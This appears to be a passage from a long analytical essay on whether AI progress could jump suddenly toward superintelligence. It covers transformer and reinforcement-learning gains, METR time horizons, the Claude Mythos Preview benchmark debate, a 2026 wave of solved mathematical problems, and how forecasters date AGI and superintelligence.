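These results give mixed support to the argument that a single insight could bring superintelligence early. A couple of ideas mattered far more than all the others, but much of their benefit came years later, as developers built larger systems.

The immediate gain was still considerable. By the same curves, a modern transformer was worth about a 77-fold increase in computing at the budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Other estimates for that period range from 20-fold to 60-fold. Computing budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, and a common estimate is that methods were improving about threefold a year. Together, these had the effect of multiplying computing by about 12 every year. At that pace, a 77-fold gain is a little under two years of progress. The threefold rate includes the transformer's own contribution, so the jump would be somewhat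 larger measured against earlier progress alone. It would still be far smaller than the jumps in the history of technology that equalled a century or more of progress.

### When would an overhang make the jump bigger?

If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, developers switching from LSTMs would have gained a factor of several hundred at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues more generally that an idea that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if someone finds it after computing budgets have grown. The extra computing is then an overhang, and the jump is bigger if the discovery comes later.

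*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model of how methods and computing depend on each other. If A is the quality of the methods and T is the amount of computing used for training, then:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose A is 10 and T is 100, so capability is 1,000. If a new idea raises A to 1,000, capability rises only to 100 × 100, or 10,000. The methods are a hundred times better, but the system is only ten times as capable, and getting the rest of the benefit requires more computing. If T had already been 1,000, the same idea would have raised capability from 10,000 to 1,000,000, a hundredfold increase.

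An idea therefore causes the biggest jump when developers already have enough computing to do much more with better methods. They have far more computing than they did in 2017, but we can't tell whether undiscovered methods could do much more with it. If Byrnes is right that the next paradigm will need very little computing, developers already have more than enough.

The idea would also have to remain undiscovered while budgets grew. Forethought doubts that an idea as good as the transformer could go undiscovered for long, because at 2026 budgets even a badly built transformer would be about 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. An idea could go undiscovered for longer if it looked bad in cheap tests, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small systems worse but large ones better. To find such a method, somebody would have to spend a lot of money on it after it had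 failed every small test.

### What others make of the evidence

In his reply, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho largely accepts that some ideas gain value with scale, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and thinks better training data is also an important part of the explanation. AI had improved over the previous year although training budgets had hardly grown, which is hard to explain by scale. His best guess is that methods and data together bring about a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put many different tests on a single scale, had earlier estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

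Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. The comparison begins after the transformer, so it leaves out the most valuable idea. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that design work helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. If data is as important as they found, much of AI's recent progress came from many separate efforts to collect and filter text rather than from a single insight.

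Gundlach's later paper, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found signs that the original count missed some ideas. It analysed a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year through many small changes, none of which clearly became more valuable with scale. That rate would give a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, whereas the earlier experiments implied only 2.85-fold. Part of the difference may come from tricks that work only on small models.

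The rate of efficiency progress strongly affects whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI research with a fixed number of people and computers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's share of research tasks and its efficiency, meaning how much research it gets out of the same computing, both grow fast enough. AI's share of tasks is probably growing fast enough, but efficiency growth is borderline. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of computing for training, so if better methods help mainly in larger training runs, 49% is probably too high.

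### Later improvements to the transformer

Mixture of experts may be worth much more than the twofold gain in Gundlach's reconstruction. Forethought cites two studies that estimated the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with the amount of compute used. By contrast, one study found that filtering the training data helps when compute is limited but does harm when there is a lot of it.

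Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested a method that adds layers to a network while it is training. The gain was 1.55-fold at 10^20 operations and 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7-fold at 10^25. A model trained with eight times as much computing as any used to fit their curve performed close to the prediction. The gain grows slowly with scale, since the projected figure less than doubles over a 100,000-fold increase in computing. Muon, a newer method of adjusting a network as it learns, saves a similar amount of computing at every scale, about 1.4-fold.

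### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

The idea behind reasoning models has probably brought the largest single leap in AI's performance in recent years, according to Forethought. These models are trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training, the first stage of learning from text, to match the company's first reasoning model, o1, on a set of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain, with a central figure of about tenfold. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the computing used. At the pace of progress used above for the transformer, a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of progress.

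Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, and developers have to pay for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a success to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in 20 attempts, the chance is over 99%. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that this kind of training began to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed some of the time.

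Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the connection with chess. They trained models on records of human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more of the earlier training improved faster during reinforcement learning and ended up better. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. An idea that would probably have achieved little with the models of 2019 therefore brought a large gain soon after developers applied it to those of 2024. This is a good example of an overhang, because the models the idea needed already existed.

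Reinforcement learning was also good value at first, because developers had been using so little of it. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that it takes about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much pre-training. But if reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive.

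In November 2025, Ord thought developers had nearly run out of gains that took little computing power. AI systems have kept improving quickly since then, so developers have either found more efficient ways to use reinforcement learning or made progress by other means.

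## Have the measured abilities of AI systems jumped?

People notice when an AI system does something that no earlier one could, which can happen suddenly even if the progress behind it is steady. Few notice the steps in that progress, such as a new method that halves the computing a system needs.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in about 12% of attempts, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. At 99% per step, it will finish in about 82% of attempts, so its users will see it go from usually failing to usually working.

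The table shows what happens if developers halve the error rate every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | Less than one in a billion |
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 88% | 53% |

Progress is equally fast in each of these years. Someone who tested the system only on the 100-step task would see almost no success for two years, then a rise from under 1% to over 50% in the next three. The example is simpler than real work, where some steps are harder than others and a system can often go back and fix a mistake.

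### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of the language model GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extending the scores of the smaller models. If abilities really appear like this, developers could train a somewhat larger model and be surprised by what it can do.

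Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They pointed out that more than 90% of the supposed cases of emergence in one large collection of tests came from two ways of scoring, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for getting some digits right, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to "emerge" in image-recognition systems by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

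Later work supports parts of both papers. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks even a smooth score stays at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain point, so harsh scoring can't explain every case. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that after extra training on a single task, models gained the ability at a smaller size than usual. They used this to predict when larger models, trained with up to about four times as much computing, would gain the ability without the extra training.

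A sudden rise in a test score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the system. People can sometimes predict the rise with the right measurements, but only if they know which ability to look for. Whether the underlying change was sudden or gradual may hardly matter to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

### METR's time horizons

METR uses a measure that does not saturate as quickly as an ordinary test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

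1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people in the comparison are also new to each task, so a task that takes them two hours might take much less time for someone who knows the project.

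In the earlier example, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a system can complete half the time. That number is about seven if the system gets 10% of steps wrong, and 69 if it gets 1% wrong. If the error rate kept halving at a steady pace, time horizons would double at the same pace, and no single breakthrough would be necessary. Real tasks don't quite fit this pattern. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It seems to lack particular skills as well as making random mistakes.

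Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A single model a year ahead of this trend would have a horizon about ten times as long as expected.

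METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Because it had so few tasks of that length, METR could not easily have distinguished a rise to 20 hours from a jump to 100. A jump can therefore go undetected when models are near the limit of what a test can measure.

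The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it wouldn't affect how fast the horizons double, because it would multiply them all by the same amount. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

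### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether AI progress had sped up used four measures: time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and two other indexes, one that Epoch built from mathematics tests and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and scored how well it predicted later data, mainly from the next six months. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the test.

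On the first three measures, a step followed by a steeper line for reasoning models gave the most accurate forecasts. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the data show an acceleration but not its exact shape.

We can estimate the initial step from scores on Epoch AI's index. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and in September o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, scored 136.6. At the old rate, that 6.6-point gain would have taken about 13 months. It took nearly three, so the jump was equivalent to about ten months of extra progress. Given Epoch's margin of error for o1-mini, the jump could be anywhere from three to 13 months.

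The faster trend soon mattered more than the jump itself. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, 8 more than before. Over two years the difference adds up to 16 points, which would have taken 2.7 years to gain at the old rate. By 2026, a forecaster who noticed the jump but expected the old pace to return would have been much further wrong than one who missed the jump but noticed the new pace.

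Reasoning may not have caused all of this. Within the same few months, developers also began to use more computing to answer each question, and more reinforcement learning. In an earlier analysis that looked for a single change of pace, Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 40% in October 2024 on METR's measure, but by 90% in April 2024 on its own index. April was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so the change may have begun with better training of ordinary models.

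Epoch found neither a step nor an acceleration on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers have not concentrated on training models for those conditions. Epoch could also easily have missed a change, because there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Progress was still fast throughout. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of the tasks that models can complete on this test doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes in June 2023 to 38 hours in February 2026.

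### Why checkable tasks may exaggerate the change

The three measures that show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks. Such tasks can be marked automatically, which makes them convenient for both testing and training models. Progress is therefore likely to be fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

Suppose AI now improves three times as fast as before on checkable work and at the old pace on everything else. An index made up of 90% checkable tasks would show progress at 2.8 times the old pace. If only half of all real work is checkable, progress across that work would average twice the old pace.

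METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is direct evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, but METR has not tracked these tasks long enough to know how fast models are improving at them.

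Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Extending the trend with scores from Epoch's index gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. The central estimate from real work is about 12 minutes for OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about nine minutes for Google. When Naam compared the same models in the trend and the work data, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

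The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, and some of the jobs staff gave to AI may have been impossible, so the true gap could be smaller. But OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, the acceleration in test scores will be a poor guide to how soon AI could do most of an AI researcher's job.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, described a "striking leap" in the model's test scores. Others who examined much of the same evidence found almost no jump.

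Anthropic's claim relies on its own version of Epoch's index, which includes many unpublished tests. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on this version. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, used only published results and compared Mythos with other companies' models. The following month, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index.

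| Estimate by | What it measures | How far ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General ability, on its own index | About 5 months |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, on a reconstruction of Epoch's index | 1 to 2 months |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity | 0.75 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, mainly exploiting known weaknesses | 7 months (90% range: 3 to 13) |

The estimates of general ability differ partly because Anthropic's trend includes only its own models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored 161.7 on Epoch's public index, slightly above the sceptical analysis's estimate of 160.4 to 161.5 for Mythos Preview. The jump was larger for Anthropic than for the field as a whole. Using the announcement date may also make Mythos Preview look further ahead of the trend, since other models are dated by when they became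 available to everyone.

On cybersecurity, Epoch's estimate is more convincing because it came later and used better evidence. Some early results were for an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* relied most heavily on a test called CyberGym, which Epoch considers close to saturated, so it took newer, harder tests to show how much better the finished model was. This sceptical analysis also noted that no model had completed the harder of two simulated network attacks built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute later found that the finished model completed it in three out of ten attempts.

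The easier of those two attacks has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, but its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached step 28 in its best attempt.

A score can also jump because the test is faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which put it ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had already found faults in 82 of the problems that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved all the problems except those 82 would score 83.6%, so *How good is Mythos?* suggests that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the answers. Anthropic had looked for memorisation and concluded that it was not the main reason for the improvement.

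It's harder to measure how much the model improved at finding new weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses on public record across 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

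### What caused the Mythos jump?

If a single idea produced Mythos Preview's gains, they would be a small example of the kind of jump that could bring superintelligence early. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from one important idea or several.

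Another possible explanation is that the model was simply bigger. According to leaked information, it belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus series. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only 1 point above the old trend, well within the margin of error. A research advance that helps every model should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless it arrived too late or works mainly in large models. I expect a jump from size alone to happen once per increase in size, and people who track spending on computing could partly predict it.

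Anthropic also measured how much its trend had steepened, and found a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the new trend begins. The highest figure starts the new trend at Opus 4.6, so it is based on only two models, released two months apart. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

There is now some evidence that AI progress has sped up. METR found that progress at Anthropic has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain this, which makes model size a less convincing explanation for the whole period. METR thought help from AI was the main cause by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when Mythos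 Preview was presumably in development. It cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

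### Claude Fable 5.2

The best score on Epoch's public index jumped again in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In June the record had been 162.5, held by Claude Fable 5. At the usual 14 points a year, the 11.5-point gain since June would have taken nearly ten months instead of five, so the jump put the record about five months ahead of the usual pace.

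Part of this gain was catching up, because the best score had risen by less than a point between late April, when it was 161.7, and June. Measured from April, the gain is 12.3 points in six and a half months, and the jump is four months. GPT-6 Astra had already covered more than half of the distance since June, so no single model was responsible for the whole gain.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 by November 17. A secret insight at one company would normally give it a longer lead. Either both companies had the same new methods, or their gains came from things both were already doing, such as using more computing power and more reinforcement learning.

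Tests probably overstate how far AI has come in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others some of Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

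### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The most dramatic recent figures come from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

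We can convert this into years of earlier progress:

1. The 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced at most 31 solutions, or about 0.9 a year.
2. At that rate, 32 solutions would take at least 35 years.
3. Subtracting the six months that passed leaves a jump of more than 34 years.

If we instead use the record year as the old rate, 32 solutions would take eight years, and the jump is seven and a half years. That is still far larger than any jump on Epoch's index.

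The solutions arrived over several months, so this was strictly a huge acceleration rather than a single step. This pace can't last on this list, because at 64 solutions a year the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

Over roughly the same period, the best score on Epoch's index moved about five months ahead of its trend. The same AI progress amounted to months on one measure and decades on another, which supports the warning in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) that such scales have no fixed unit. A small gain in general ability may be enough to solve many problems that were just out of reach.

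A single new idea does not explain the whole wave well. OpenAI and Anthropic both produced major results, and each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. AI also doesn't seem to have found one narrow trick, such as searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably helped with many of the solutions, but developers were already using it in 2024, so it doesn't explain why the wave came in 2026.

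Single ideas mattered in this wave of solved problems. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture also settled the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, so the 32 problems may represent fewer than 32 separate discoveries.

A crossed threshold fits the timing better. Suppose a proof has 200 steps that must all be right. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about once in 29,000 attempts, and one that does so 97% of the time will succeed about once in 440. Because a computer can check each proof, developers can make a thousand attempts and keep any that works. Over those thousand attempts, improving from 95% to 97% raises the chance of getting at least one correct proof from about 3% to about 90%.

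More effort could produce the same result, but at 95% per step, developers would need about 65,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. In this example, raising reliability by two percentage points has the same effect as multiplying effort by about 65. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, since a model that lacks the key idea may fail in the same way every time. Companies also had good reason to aim at famous problems, which would raise the count on a list ranked by fame.

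My best guess is that steadily improving models crossed a threshold just when companies were willing to pay for very many attempts. The companies have not published all their methods, so they may have an important secret idea.

Other kinds of work may have thresholds too, though making thousands of attempts helps much less when a computer can't check the answers. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which showed that models were below the threshold but not how far below. Similarly, a year earlier AI had solved almost no famous mathematical problems.

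## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and how accurate have AI forecasts been?

Hardly anyone predicted that AI would solve dozens of famous mathematical problems in 2026, which is a reason to check forecasters' records before relying on their dates for superintelligence. Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are often forecasting different events.

### Which event, and by when?

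*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of respondents forecast when machines could do every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should have been the same or earlier.

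*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, attributes the gap partly to the time businesses need to adopt new technology. But both questions, from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), were about what would be feasible. A more likely explanation is that "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, while "task" makes them think of something smaller. Even for a single event, the way the question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts tend to be earlier when people name the year the chance reaches 50% than when they estimate the chance for a particular year.

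These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran a newer survey in December 2024 and announced the results under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, expected the first general AI system in November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. To qualify, a single system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. A system could pass all four tests and still be far from superintelligence, or outdo every living scientist and fail only because it couldn't assemble the car.

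In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and uses two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

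| Forecaster | Event | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Other researchers in the same survey | Machines can do every occupation | October 2023 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including the model car | January 2026 | 50% by November 2033 |
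| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | June 2026 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | AI transforms the world | 2026 | 10% within about three years, 50% by 2038, 90% only after more than a century |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Where people work also seems to matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff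 see unreleased systems, so they may know more, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

### From AGI to superintelligence

None of the dates in the table is strictly for superintelligence, though the last event comes close. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of being able to do every task.

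Alexander expects a shorter wait, but how much shorter depends on what counts as superintelligence. His median is four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. For AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year, it is ten. Adding these to his AGI median of 2034 gives 2038 for the first kind of superintelligence and 2044 for the second. The same person, with the same beliefs about AI, can therefore give dates six years apart. (Adding medians is only a rough method, and in the scenario he finds most likely, the second kind arrives in the late 2030s.)

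His rough median for superintelligence is 2038, but his figures also allow for a much earlier date. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and gives the step from AGI to the first kind of superintelligence a 25% chance of taking less than a year. If the two are independent, there is about a 6% chance that both happen, which would mean superintelligence by the end of 2028, about two years from now. They probably aren't independent, because he thinks AI's help with AI research could shorten both waits. If early AGI always led to a quick second step, the chance would be 25%.

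The AI Futures Project's update mentions a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which implies that superintelligence itself is about a year away, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software, without more chips. Tadepalli's simulations showed that this is far from certain.

### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose two forecasters both say at the end of 2026 that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2033. One gives it a 5% chance of arriving in the next two years, and the other gives it 25%. We can work out the rest of their forecasts if we assume that each forecaster's probabilities for the length of the wait follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

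| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 5% | 25% |
| Chance by the end of 2033 | 50% | 50% |
| Year in which the chance reaches 90% | 2045 | 2102 |

The second forecaster thinks superintelligence is five times as likely to arrive in the next two years as the first forecaster does, and also more likely not to arrive this century, because the second is much less sure about the date. With the same median, more uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely, although people often assume that someone who is unsure about AI should worry less about early dates.

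A single date can also be the forecaster's most likely year rather than their median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in the year they thought most likely, but many readers took it as the date by which the group expected AGI. In November 2025 they added a note that their medians had been somewhat later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance it won't arrive then.

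### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The project's method is worth following because it shows how much a date can depend on a few guesses. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The simplest version of the method starts with how much AI speeds up programmers now, and assumes that the speed-up, minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady pace:

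months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20 times. These figures give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which he also considered, moves the date to November 2027. If the doubling time stays at five months but the present speed-up is only 1.04 times, the lowest he thought plausible, the date is spring 2030. The present speed-up is hard to measure because programmers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and uncertainty about it alone can move the date by two years.

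Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on speed-ups, company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave him almost the same answer. He guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. According to the post, the forecasters might have favoured inputs that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast a few months later. From METR's estimate that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, mostly thanks to AI, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's help alone was making it 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

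- Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their full model that match METR's figure gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

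Most of these estimates rely on data from one company, so if that data is misleading, they could all be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. But when an event happens that a forecaster gave less than a 4% chance, the forecaster should change the forecast a great deal.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

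Expected dates had already moved in both directions. At the start of 2025, soon after the first reasoning models, the Metaculus date for general AI was July 2031. 80,000 Hours recounts that training models on mathematics and programming didn't make them better at everything else, although many people had hoped it would, and the new models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. By January 2026, the Metaculus date was 28 months later, in November 2033.

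Some of that delay would have happened without any bad news. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always about seven years, so each year it doesn't happen moves the median date back by a year. On that assumption, only about 16 of the 28 months reflect growing pessimism. Even those 16 months are hard to justify from test scores, because the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at its new, faster rate throughout 2025.

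Expectations changed again in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released much better programming models on the same day. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. 80,000 Hours suspected that people had overreacted both times. In January its presenter had said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, an outcome the AI Futures Project now thinks likely.

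In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would take 49 months, until about May 2029, and at 75% it would take 43 months, until about November 2028. According to METR's report, however, AI's contribution to research, the measure that matters most for a feedback loop, is now five months ahead of the scenario.

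### When AI came sooner than predicted

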